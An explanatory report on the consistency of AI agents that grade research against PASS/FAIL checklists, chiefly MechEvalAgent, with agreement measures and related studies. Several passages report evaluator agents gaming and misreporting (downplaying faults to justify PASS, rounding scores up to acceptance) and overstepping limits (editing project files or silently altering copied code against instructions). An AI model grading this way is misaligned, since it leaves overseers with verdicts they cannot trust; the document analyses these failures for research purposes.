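# Why an AI agent that grades research against a checklist changes its verdict from run to run

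## How an agent grades research, and how its consistency is measured

Scientists check one another's work mainly through peer review, in which they read a paper and judge whether its claims are sound. Reviewers often lack the time to run the code behind the results. AI systems now write research papers too, which gives reviewers more to check, and several research groups have begun to use AI for part of the checking.

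An evaluator agent is an AI model that uses tools to open files and run code, and gives verdicts on someone else's work. It marks each requirement on a checklist as PASS or FAIL. When the same agent grades the same project again with the same checklist and instructions, some of the verdicts change. Anyone who relies on such a grade needs to know how often this happens, and whether the changes reflect something about the project or only about the grader.

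### From a folder of files to a verdict

An evaluator agent typically starts with the paper, the plan the researchers wrote beforehand, the code with its data and logs, and the checklist. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) gave a package of this kind to their agent MechEvalAgent, which returned a PASS or FAIL and a short reason for each checklist item.

In an invented example, a team has trained a program to detect sarcastic comments, and one checklist item reads "key design choices are justified". The team made three such choices: it used a medium-sized model, flagged a comment whenever the program's confidence exceeded 0.3, and dropped all comments shorter than five words. The team gives a reason for the model's size in its paper. The reason for the 0.3 threshold is in a log file, which shows that the team tried several values and that this one produced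 the fewest errors. Nobody wrote down why the short comments were dropped.

The agent reads the checklist item, opens the paper and looks for the choices and the reasons given for them. It may then read the code, search the logs, or rerun a script to see whether another value would have done worse. The result of each step influences the next, and the item does not specify how many files the agent must open before giving a verdict. At some point the agent stops looking, forms a finding (for example, that two choices are explained and one is not) and writes a verdict with a reason.

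A single-call judge works differently. It is an AI model that reads one prompt and answers, without tools. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write its verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work and C is whatever else the prompt contains, such as the checklist. For an agent they describe a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and at the end ŷ = g(s_T).

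The agent's state s is the work it is grading and everything it has found so far. The agent takes an action a, such as opening a file, receives an observation o, and updates its state. The verdict depends on the final state. The sign ~ means that the agent samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same state can lead to different actions.

Being able to look beyond the transcript helps a judge find failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with expert labels of the failures in 50 records of AI agents doing research. A single-call judge that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, and an agent that could open the code, logs and data found 80.7%. Access to the files probably explains much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the agent also followed a structured rubric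 and an automatic checker sent its weaker analyses back to be redone.

### Where two runs can part

A run is one complete grading, started afresh. Two runs on the sarcasm project can part at four points.

Runs can first diverge when the model generates its output. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. Software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so one run may begin by checking the paper's methods section and another by checking the configuration file. Even when the software always picks the most probable piece, small numerical differences in the computation can change which piece that is.

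The runs may then collect different evidence. In the run that began with the configuration file, the agent finds the value 0.3, looks for its origin and reaches the log. In the run that began with the methods section, the agent may never open the logs, and so finds a justification for only one of the three choices. Code that the agent reruns can also return slightly different numbers each time. Runs of a single-call judge cannot diverge at this stage, because they all receive the same prompt.

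Even if both runs open the same files, they can interpret the item differently. The item doesn't specify whether dropping short comments is a "key" choice or routine cleaning, or whether a log of tried values counts as a justification without a sentence about it in the paper.

The checklist has no verdict between PASS and FAIL, so the remaining source of variation is the threshold at which mixed evidence becomes a FAIL. Two runs can find the same evidence and both conclude that two choices are justified and one is not, yet one run gives a PASS because most of the choices have reasons while the other gives a FAIL because one has none.

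The four causes work together. If the model's computation and its tools behaved identically every time, every run would be the same and no verdict would change, however vague the checklist item. When they do vary, a vague item can let a small difference early in a run change the verdict. With a specific item like "the folder contains a plan file", runs can search the project in different orders and still reach the same answer. The cause of a changed verdict therefore can't be identified from the verdict alone, and someone has to compare which files each run opened and what reason it gave.

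### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is the unanimity rate, the share of items that get the same verdict in every run. Some studies report its complement. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a judge mark 400 code changes five times each and reported the share of criteria whose five verdicts were not unanimous.

The flip rate measures how often a verdict changes between runs, commonly as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. It is lower than the share of cases without a unanimous verdict when some runs still agree with each other. For example, when three runs split two against one, only two of the three possible pairs disagree. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives both measures, as agreement rates, for a model that judged the same comparisons three times, picking a winner or declaring a tie. All three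 runs agreed in 76.3% of cases, while pairs of runs agreed in 84.2%. If every split were two against one, the expected pairwise agreement would be 76.3% plus a third of the remaining 23.7%, which is also 84.2%.

Both measures overstate the consistency of a judge that passes nearly everything. For example, if two runs grade the same 100 items and each fails 5, but no item fails in both, the runs still agree on 90 items.

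Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, it is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two graders would reach by handing out verdicts at random in their usual proportions. In the example pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. That is slightly worse than chance. Had each run passed half the items and agreed on 90 of them, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.8.

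Real gradings can be this lopsided. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two judges marked 989 research reports written by AI agents, partly against negative criteria that seldom applied. Out of 25,164 marks on these criteria, one judge found that the criterion applied 262 times and the other 151 times. They agreed on 99.0% of the marks, but kappa was only 0.39. The counts imply that both judges found the same fault about 80 times. Kappa can be this low even when there are few disagreements. The judges differed on only about 250 marks, but when one found a fault, the other often did not.

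Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of graders, even when some verdicts are missing. It is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can treat each run of one judge as a separate grader and compute alpha across the runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) did this for judges of chatbot answers. The most consistent judge gave the same judgement in all three runs in 61.3% of cases and had an alpha of 0.563, below the study's desired level of 0.8.

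### Three runs of one item

Some simple probability shows what repeated grading can and cannot do. Let p be the chance that a single run passes a given item, and suppose three runs are independent. All three pass with probability p³ and all three fail with probability (1 − p)³, so the chance of unanimity is

p³ + (1 − p)³.

The three verdicts must then be combined into one. Under the all-pass rule, an item counts as PASS only if every run passed it, which happens with probability p³. Under the majority rule, two passes are enough. Exactly two passes can occur in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), so the item counts as PASS with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

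| Chance that one run passes the item | All three runs agree | PASS under the all-pass rule | PASS under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.972 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.343 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.730 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

At p = 0.9, the all-pass rule fails the item about 27 times in 100, and the majority rule fails it about 3 times. Neither rule is correct in general, because p is the chance that the agent gives a PASS, not the chance that its verdict is right. If the item about design choices should fail but the agent passes it nine times in ten, a majority vote makes the error more frequent.

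Unanimity also depends on the number of runs. With p = 0.9, it falls from 0.73 over three runs to 0.66 over four and 0.59 over five, even though the judge is the same. Unanimity rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

An average over a whole checklist also hides how the inconsistency is spread across items. Suppose 85% of the items are unanimous over three runs. Every item could have a p of about 0.95, so that any of them occasionally gets a different verdict, or four-fifths of the items could never change while the other fifth are coin flips, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 is also 0.85. A split verdict, one that passed in some runs and failed in others, is mostly chance in the first case but identifies a coin-flip item in the second. Even in the second case, three runs would agree on about a quarter of the coin-flip items, which would then look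 settled. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something closer to the second case for two judges that repeatedly chose the better of two answers. The flip rate averaged about 14% over 29 questions, but many questions never flipped and some came close to 50%.

All of this assumes independent runs. Runs are not independent if the first leaves notes in the project folder and the second reads them, or if the software returns a stored answer instead of computing a new one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off such storage for their repeat tests. If the second and third runs always copy the first, unanimity is 1 and both rules pass the item with probability p, so the extra runs add no information. Partial copying also makes the judge look steadier than it is. If the three runs copy one another half the time and are independent otherwise, an item with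 p = 0.9 is unanimous with probability 0.865 instead of 0.73.

### Agreement with whom

"Agreement" can refer to agreement between repeated runs of the same judge, between two different judges, or between a judge and a human grader. High agreement of one kind does not guarantee high agreement of another.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents write 135 follow-up papers to existing scientific work, then graded the papers with a judge agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers using the same checklist and a second judge, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the same judge graded a paper more than once, its runs agreed on 93 to 99% of items for the first judge and 98 to 100% for the second, though the second judge's figure rests on only four papers. The two judges agreed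 with each other on 82.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. On research integrity, the first judge passed 6 of the 30 papers and the second passed 12. Rerunning either judge would have revealed little of this disagreement. Nobody has reviewed the 438 items on which they differed, so it is unknown which judge is closer to a human expert. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

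Measuring a judge's agreement with humans requires human verdicts, which are not fully consistent either. In a study by Fei and colleagues, three experts labelled research failures and reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another only after five rounds of refining the categories. The agent judge had a kappa of 0.75 against those experts, and the single-call judge had 0.53.

A judge can also repeat the same error every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 chatbot answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of nine human graders (0.275, where 1 is perfect) and were on average 23 points too high. This systematic lean towards the favourable verdict is called leniency, and repeating the grading does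 not remove it. Norman and colleagues found a similar case among single-call judges that pick the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, but its choice depended heavily on which answer came first in the prompt.

These are small models grading chatbot answers, so their error rates are weak evidence about a current agent that reads a whole research project. But the statistical point still applies. If an evaluator agent accepts the lack of an explanation for the short comments in every run, the item never gets a split verdict, and a person who checks only split verdicts will miss it.

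## MechEvalAgent: thirty interpretability projects graded three times

In February 2026, Bai and colleagues reported on thirty research projects that MechEvalAgent had graded three times each. They compared its verdicts with those of human graders and suggested that a person should look at any item whose verdict changes between runs.

All thirty projects are in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the aim as finding a short algorithm that explains a model's decisions on a given task. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small group of the network's components that does one job. For example, a circuit might let a language model complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

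In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Tan explains why the field suits AI agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims directly, for instance by switching off the relevant components and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. An evaluator agent can rerun the same test. However, the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, as Sun and Toneva point out, so graders can disagree about a finding even when its code runs without errors.

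### What the agent checked

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It uses Scribe, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, to work in notebooks, files that keep code together with its output. According to Goodfire's *you and your research agent*, agents are far more effective at experiments when they can use a notebook. The notebook also records what the agent ran and which errors it encountered.

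Bai and colleagues divided a 23-item checklist among several agents, each grading one group of items. They group consistency and instruction following under coherence, and execution quality and replication quality under reproducibility. The counts below are calculated from the FAIL rates they report for each item. These counts use the combined verdict from three runs under the all-pass rule, and the totals include a few items that the agent marked as not applicable.

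| Group | Items | What the agent checks | Verdicts | FAILs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 | Whether plan, code, results and conclusions match, and whether the evidence is strong enough | 150 | 41 |
| Instruction following | 4 | Whether an AI researcher did the experiment it was given | 80 | 7 |
| Execution quality | 4 | Whether the code runs, is correct, and contains nothing redundant or irrelevant | 120 | 72 |
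| Replication quality | 7 | Whether another agent can repeat the experiment and reach the same results | 190 | 13 |
| Generalizability | 3 | Whether the findings hold for a new model or new data, and the method works on another task | 90 | 5 |

The replication items involve the most work. One agent redoes the experiment from the plan and the code in a new session, without seeing the original report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results, which must match to within 5%. For generalizability, the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset.

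An AI agent produced twenty of the thirty projects. For ten of these, it had to test a specific hypothesis from published work, for example by finding the circuit behind the "John and Mary" sentence. For the other ten, it received only an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten projects were code repositories that human researchers published with their papers. These usually had no separate plan, so Bai and colleagues took the goals, claims and methods from the papers and left out the items on instruction following.

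Three of the study's authors also graded the projects by hand, one person per project, with the same checklist and instructions. They reran the code and tested whether the findings generalised, which took 2.2 hours per project on average. The agent usually took less than half an hour for an agent-made project and about an hour for a human-written one, so three agent runs take roughly as long as one human grading.

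### How often the three runs agreed

For most checklist items, all three runs gave the same verdict in over 90% of the projects. Bai and colleagues describe consistency, instruction following, generalizability and replication as mostly stable, but don't include execution quality in that list. They plot how often all three runs agreed on each item without giving the numbers, so it is unclear how much lower agreement was on the execution items.

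Even at a unanimity rate of 90%, about two of the 22 items that apply to an agent-made project would get a split verdict.

The high rate is also due in large part to items that almost never failed. A split verdict counts as a FAIL under the all-pass rule, so an item that failed in 10% of the projects had a split verdict in at most 10% of them. Fifteen of the 23 items failed in 10% of the projects or fewer. Unless runs disagreed about whether an item applied, these fifteen had a unanimity rate of at least 90%, even if the agent graded inconsistently when there was a fault to find. One of them, which requires that the repeated experiment add no unsupported information, received no FAIL in any of the 90 gradings.

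The other eight items are more informative about the agent's consistency because they received 121 of the 138 FAILs. Four are the execution items, and the other four cover whether the code follows the plan, whether the team justified its choices, whether it reported the uncertainty of its results, and whether the repeated experiment gave matching numbers. A unanimity rate for these eight items alone would better show how the agent behaves on a flawed project.

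### Explanations for the changed verdicts

Bai and colleagues attribute the instability to two main factors. A checklist of PASS or FAIL items cannot cover every situation, so the agent interprets the same item differently from run to run. They also observed that Claude Code tends to avoid negative feedback and to use ambiguities in an item to justify a PASS. They do not report how many of the split verdicts each factor accounts for.

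Reluctance can contribute to a split verdict only if it determines the verdict in some runs but not others. The single FAIL may then be the correct judgment of the evidence, and a majority vote would discard it.

Verdicts may also change because each run collects different evidence. Bai and colleagues tested a version of the agent that could read the whole project but not run any code. On each of the three generalizability items, this version failed between 87% and 90% of the projects, while the full system failed between 3% and 10%. Its agreement with the human graders on these items was 20.0%, compared with 81.1% for the full system. Two runs of the same system usually differ much less than this, but a run in which the agent gives up after an installation error has similar evidence to the restricted version and may reach the same verdict.

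### When one run in three gives a FAIL

MechEvalAgent combines its three runs with the all-pass rule by default. Bai and colleagues also tried the majority rule. If every run gives either PASS or FAIL, there are four possible outcomes.

| Runs that gave a FAIL | All-pass rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PASS | PASS |
| 1 | FAIL | PASS |
| 2 | FAIL | FAIL |
| 3 | FAIL | FAIL |

The rules give different results only when exactly one run failed the item, so any difference in their agreement with humans comes from those items.

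The agent's verdicts matched the human verdicts in 86.4% of cases for the replications of published work and 80.5% for each of the other two groups, the open-ended projects and the human-written ones. The average is about 82.5%. Overall agreement was 89.4% under the majority rule.

Bai and colleagues do not say which rule produced the three lower figures. It was most likely the all-pass rule, since that is their default and they present 89.4% as an improvement from majority voting. But they also say the human evaluation covered only the first of the three runs, so the lower figures could instead describe that run alone.

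The second reading, in which the lower figures describe the first run, is unlikely. The checklist yields 630 verdicts across the thirty projects, so a rise from 82.5% to 89.4% means about 43 more matches with the human graders. Under this reading, majority voting could change a verdict only where the other two runs outvoted the first. Each run should be the odd one out in about a third of split verdicts, so 43 changes would imply around 130 splits. Every split includes a FAIL, and only 138 items received any FAIL. Almost none of the failures would then have been unanimous, including the 41 in the consistency group, which Bai and colleagues call mostly stable.

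If the lower figures do use the all-pass rule, the human graders passed more of the items with a lone FAIL than they failed. Switching to the majority rule turns each lone FAIL into a PASS, which adds a match if the human passed the item and removes one if the human failed it. A net gain of 43 matches therefore means that the humans passed about 43 more of these items than they failed, and that at least 7% of all verdicts were split. These are estimates, because the published percentages are rounded and Bai and colleagues do not explain how they counted items marked as not applicable.

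One checklist item requires projects to report uncertainty, with something like error bars or a statistical test. 80% of the projects failed it under both rules, so no project can have had a lone FAIL on it.

### Missed faults and false alarms

The majority rule looks better if the human verdicts are correct. But Bai and colleagues report in their abstract that the agent found 51 issues the human graders had missed. When the agent fails an item that the human passed, that verdict lowers the agreement rate but also adds to the count of missed issues.

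The figure of 51 is uncertain. In the text, Bai and colleagues count 67 failures that both the agent and a human found, 20 that only a human found and 51 that only the agent found. Their breakdown by dimension implies 69, 17 and 68, and they do not explain the difference. If 68 is correct, the majority rule would turn at least 43 of the agent's 68 additional FAILs into PASS verdicts. Agreement with humans would then rise because most of the findings that humans had supposedly missed would be gone.

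The count of 68 also limits how often the human graders can have sided with a lone FAIL. The difference has to be about 43, so even if all 68 additional FAILs came from a single run, the human graders can have failed at most 25 other items with a lone FAIL. They therefore sided with PASS on at least 68 of 93 lone FAILs, or about 73%. If the count were 51 instead of 68, this minimum would be higher.

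At least some of the additional findings are real. One project examined how a language model completes acronyms, and its report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for the circuit it found. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it got 0.72, which is outside the 5% tolerance. The original code used only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this. The agent noticed the discrepancy in all three runs, while the human grader found no problem. A majority vote would keep this FAIL, but it counts against the agent when the human verdict is the standard.

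Human graders also marked items as failed for the wrong reason. In a project on how a model represents uncertainty, the grader objected that the research agent had switched to a different model without justification, but the code switches only if the first model fails to load. But in a project on multilingual instructions, the human noticed, and MechEvalAgent did not, that a value the report presented as support for a neuron's role came from a single translation task instead of an average over the full task.

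The graders also rated the agent's assessments, which averaged at least 4.7 out of 5 in each of the three dimensions. The ratings were high even for the item on redundant code, where the agent's verdict matched the human one in only 30 to 40% of the projects. The graders apparently found many of the agent's objections reasonable even though they had passed the item themselves. This supports the view that some disagreements come from human oversights.

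However, the graders rated only one run per project, so they never assessed the reason for a FAIL that appeared only in one of the other two runs. The ratings are therefore little evidence of whether lone FAILs are correct. A lone FAIL could be a real fault that the agent was too lenient to report in the other two runs, or a false alarm.

### How reliable the human verdicts are

Comparing an agent with human graders is informative only if the human verdicts are reliable. *ARA* (2026), which describes a different reproducibility checker, states this assumption. Its human verdicts came from full replications, in which researchers implemented the methods and ran the experiments over extended periods. The MechEvalAgent graders spent 2.2 hours on around 21 items, or about six minutes each, including the time to rerun the code.

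Only one person graded each project, so the study also couldn't measure how often two humans would have agreed. This matters most for generalizability. Tan says that human reviewers may disagree about whether it means that a study's method works on other tasks, that its insight applies to other models, or that its broader idea carries over to similar contexts. Where the agent and the human disagreed on these items, two experts might have disagreed too.

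The human graders had helped develop the system, so they may have read the checklist as its designers intended or rated the agent's reasons generously. All the automated gradings came from Claude Code as it was in early 2026. A different agent, or a newer version of Claude Code, could have a different unanimity rate and a weaker or stronger tendency to avoid a FAIL.

*Beyond the Text* (2026), which tests whether the code and results of agent-written papers support their claims, used a more thorough human check. The auditors excluded 92 of 188 repositories because they lacked the evidence for a reliable judgement. They inspected the other 96 by hand, settled disagreements by discussion, and rechecked repositories where they had found no issues. A similar recheck would have been particularly useful for the items that MechEvalAgent failed and a human passed.

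### Whether a split verdict is a warning

Bai and colleagues call the instability "a useful signal, highlighting cases that warrant closer human inspection", but they do not report whether split verdicts were wrong more often than unanimous ones. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier summary of the project, listed how to evaluate the evaluators among its unsolved problems.

The published figures allow part of the comparison. Under the all-pass rule, the combined verdict differs from the human's on at least 73% of the items with exactly one FAIL in three runs, compared with about 17.5% of all items. Much of this gap comes from the rule itself, which marks those items FAIL even though two of the three runs passed them.

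Under the majority rule, the combined verdict differs from the human's on at most 27% of the items with a lone FAIL, compared with 10.6% of all items. Because 27% is only an upper limit, the true share could be above or below 10.6%. We also can't tell from these figures how often humans disagreed when two runs gave a FAIL and one gave a PASS, because such items fail under both rules.

Bai and colleagues already have three verdicts from the agent and one from a human for each applicable item. With these, they could count how often the agent's majority verdict contradicts the human's, both when the agent's three verdicts were split and when they were unanimous. To find out how often the majority verdict is wrong, someone would also have to recheck the items on which the agent and the human disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed.

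## How MechEvalAgent read unclear items, and when it chose PASS

Bai and colleagues publish the wording of the checklist items and several examples of the agent's reasoning. Readers can use these to test the paper's two explanations for the changed verdicts, which are that some items are unclear and that the agent tends to avoid giving a FAIL.

### Items with more than one reading

Five of the 23 checklist items leave an important term open to interpretation. The table's readings of the effect-size item are invented. Its readings of the other items are based on disagreements that Bai and colleagues describe.

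| Item | Requirement, in short | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Effects are clearly non-trivial relative to the baseline or to variability | The effect only has to exceed the usual variation | The effect has to be large next to the baseline |
| Justified choices | The project explicitly justifies all key choices and intermediate conclusions | A reason that is evident from the code is enough | The report has to state the reason |
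| New model | The proposed concept holds on a new model, in at least one example | A broad similarity between the models is enough | The specific finding has to reappear |
| New method | If the project proposes a new method, it works on a similar task | The project's procedure counts as a new method | The project only applies known methods |
| Redundant code | A block repeats another block's computation without adding information | The same code run on new inputs adds information | Copied code is redundant whatever its inputs |

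A grader can judge the effect-size item by comparing the effect with the baseline or with the variation between repeated measurements. Suppose switching off a component lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 78%, and repeated measurements differ by only 0.2 points. The drop is small next to the baseline but ten times the variation, so a grader could defend either verdict.

This item caused little trouble. The agent failed two of the thirty projects on it, and on the consistency items, which include this one, its verdicts usually matched the human ones in 90 to 100% of projects. One of the two failures was clear despite the item's vague term. In the "John and Mary" project, the research agent had isolated a circuit that should have kept most of the model's preference for the right name. The circuit kept −4.2%, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the report claimed strong support for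 the hypothesis.

The item on justified choices is harder to apply because the reasons can be in different places. In the project on uncertainty, for example, only the code explained the change of model that the human grader had criticised. Bai and colleagues consider the agent's assessment more accurate. But the item requires an explicit justification, and the code doesn't explain why the second model was a suitable replacement, so the human's objection is reasonable under a strict reading.

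On the new-model item, the agent sometimes checked only whether the early layers of a new model did a similar job, a check the human graders considered too shallow. *MechEvalAgent*, the 2025 summary of the project, had already noted that the agent often interpreted generalization differently from its developers. A strict grader can also pass this item easily, since one successful example is enough.

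The new-method item applies only if the project proposes a new method. On the ten replications of published work, the agent and the human graders agreed in just 30% of cases, and Bai and colleagues say the two sides differed on what counts as a new method. The agent gave no FAIL on this item in the replications, because all its generalizability failures were in human-written projects. The human graders seem to have given only about two generalizability FAILs that the agent did not. At least five of the seven disagreements were therefore probably about whether the item applied, with one side choosing PASS and the other "not applicable".

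Agreement was similarly low on redundant code. Research agents often copy a block of code and run it on different inputs instead of writing a reusable function. MechEvalAgent marked this as redundant, but the human graders did not. The human reading is closer to the checklist item's wording, because results for new inputs are new information. MechEvalAgent applied a common standard of good programming that the item doesn't contain.

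This item matters for the study's main result. Agreement of 30 to 40% over thirty projects means 18 to 21 disagreements. If nearly all of them were a FAIL from the agent and a PASS from the human, this item accounts for more than a quarter of the 68 FAILs that only the agent gave (68 is the higher of two published counts). Many of the issues that humans "missed" may therefore be copied code that they saw and accepted.

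The items on execution quality also describe a single block of code, while the verdict covers the whole project, and they set no limit on how many blocks may be faulty. Research agents often write a block that crashes and then fix it in the next one, so a grader has to decide whether the crash still counts.

### Two items that describe a fault

Most items describe something a good project has, such as code that runs without errors. The items on redundant and irrelevant code describe faults instead. A PASS on "the block duplicates another block's computation" could mean that the statement is true, as it does for the other items, or that the project doesn't have the fault. Bai and colleagues intend the second meaning, since they count redundancy as a failure.

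The agent probably did not reverse these items throughout. If it had, its agreement with humans should have been very low on both redundant code and irrelevant code, but Bai and colleagues report the lowest agreement for redundant code and new methods, and don't mention irrelevant code. The human graders also rated the agent's reasons on redundancy highly, which would be odd if it had failed projects for having no redundant code. The agent may still have occasionally reversed an item in one run, which would produce a split verdict.

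Some judges handle reversed criteria badly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical chatbot answers while leaving the answers unchanged. The judge should have changed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one chatbot's answers and 32.2% of another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model much weaker than the one behind Claude Code, so these rates don't apply to Claude Code. But wording every item so that PASS means "true" would remove the risk and take almost no effort.

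### What a number settles

The item on matching results sets a 5% limit on deviation, and all three runs failed the acronyms project on it. The item does not specify whether to measure the deviation against the original value or the new one, but the deviation exceeds the limit either way, at 9.1% of the original correlation and 8.3% of the new one.

The repeated experiment also gave a better result than the original, with a higher correlation. Without a numeric tolerance in the item, an agent could have reasoned that this only strengthened the finding, and passed the project.

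But a numeric tolerance removes only some of the variation. The same item also covers trends and qualitative findings, for which it gives no tolerance. If an experiment involves chance, one repetition may deviate by 4% and the next by 6%, so the verdict changes even though the agent reads the item the same way both times.

### Finding a fault and excusing it

Bai and colleagues describe the agent as exploiting ambiguities. It played down negative evidence when the instructions didn't specify how to treat a failure, and in early runs it sometimes edited the project's source files to justify a PASS, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers add that evaluator agents may default to neutral or positive judgements when an item is unclear.

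In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described similar behaviour when Claude tested web applications that another agent had built. In early versions, Claude found real problems, then convinced itself that they were minor and approved the work.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) gives another example, in which an AI auditor scored research projects containing faults that the researchers had inserted. For one type of fault, the auditor correctly called the fault critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of 23 projects, it also rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. Since the auditor had identified the fault as critical, a failure to notice it can't explain the high scores. The paper suggests that AI models should list their findings and a fixed rule should calculate the verdict.

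Bai and colleagues report that stricter prompts nearly eliminated the problems in MechEvalAgent, but they give no counts from before and after. They also restricted the agent's access to files and monitored changes through version control, so the prompts may not be the only cause of the improvement. At Anthropic, the engineer read the logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and revised the prompt accordingly. After several rounds, the grading was reasonable, though Claude still missed some bugs.

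These reports mix leniency with failure to follow instructions, which needs different evidence. Researchers can measure leniency by comparing how often a judge passes work that should fail with how often it fails work that should pass. Failure to follow instructions can push a verdict either way. When MechEvalAgent had to copy and rerun the exact code, it sometimes changed the copy without saying so, which could turn a crash into a PASS. It also sometimes marked the correction of an earlier error as redundant, even when its own explanation acknowledged the fix. This leads to a FAIL, although the instructions explicitly said not to count such corrections as redundant.

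The study contains no evidence that the agent edited files in order to reach a favourable verdict, though the phrase "to justify a PASS" suggests it did. Claude Code is a coding agent whose usual job includes repairing broken code, so it may have fixed a bug out of habit and then correctly reported that the code ran. Evidence of intent could be a record of the agent planning an edit to get a PASS, or a finding that it edited files mainly when the project would otherwise have failed.

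Whatever the reason for the edits, they can affect repeated grading. If a repaired file stays in the project folder, later runs grade the repaired version and may all return a PASS that the original project did not qualify for.

### Whether unclear items drift towards PASS

If the agent resolves doubt in the project's favour, it should pass unclear items more often than human graders do. The new-model item fits this prediction, since the agent accepted broader similarities than the humans did. The redundancy item contradicts it, because the agent was stricter than the humans on that item, whose wording caused more disagreement than almost any other's. Most of the disagreement on new methods seems to be about whether the item applied, so it is weak evidence about leniency.

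The version of the agent that could not run code is another counterexample. It failed nearly every project on the generalizability items, and Bai and colleagues conclude that it gave FAIL too readily. Those items require verification through at least one example, so an agent that can't run one may be following the text when it gives a FAIL. The reluctance to give negative verdicts therefore doesn't extend to every kind of uncertainty. It may apply when an item's wording leaves room for a PASS, but not when the required evidence is missing.

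An experiment with exam answers further supports the prediction. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six single-call judges grade the same answers to twelve questions with different amounts of guidance. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer changed almost nothing. When Lin also removed the official answer, leaving no clear standard, the judges became more generous and less consistent with one another. Scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means that the choice of judge makes no difference. These were partial-credit scores with no human comparison, so they show the direction of the change better than its importance for a PASS or FAIL.

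A judge may also fill a gap in the instructions with a rule of its own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judges two answers with PASS or FAIL scores on five criteria. The judges could declare a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When each answer was better on some criteria, neither should have won, but some judges picked a winner anyway. In 577 of these cases, the judge chose the same answer after the two swapped places, and every time it was the answer that was better on more criteria.

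A similar habit would look like leniency when an agent grades research against a checklist. In the sarcasm project from the introduction, the team justified two of its three design choices. An agent that silently replaces "all key choices" with "most key choices" would pass that project. But it would fail a project that justified only one choice in three, so it has no general preference for PASS. To distinguish this habit from general leniency, researchers would need projects with different proportions of justified choices.

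Unclear wording doesn't have to produce random verdicts either. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI grading of legal answers, describes a Thai bar-exam study in which three examiners disagreed on a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none adopted the minority's reading, which was also defensible. An agent with such a strong default may interpret an unclear item the same way in every run, and the unanimous verdict then hides the ambiguity.

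### Leniency in other AI judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurement of leniency, which they call agreeableness bias. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

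The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), while a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%).

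These judges, from 2025 and earlier, assessed short comments on student code in a single call. An evaluator agent can run the code to check it, so its rates could be very different. A judge may also pass faulty work because it didn't notice the fault, not because it was lenient. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted flaws in the work of AI research agents and had judges score the original and flawed versions separately. For research reports, even the best judge gave the flawed version a lower score in only 47.5% of pairs.

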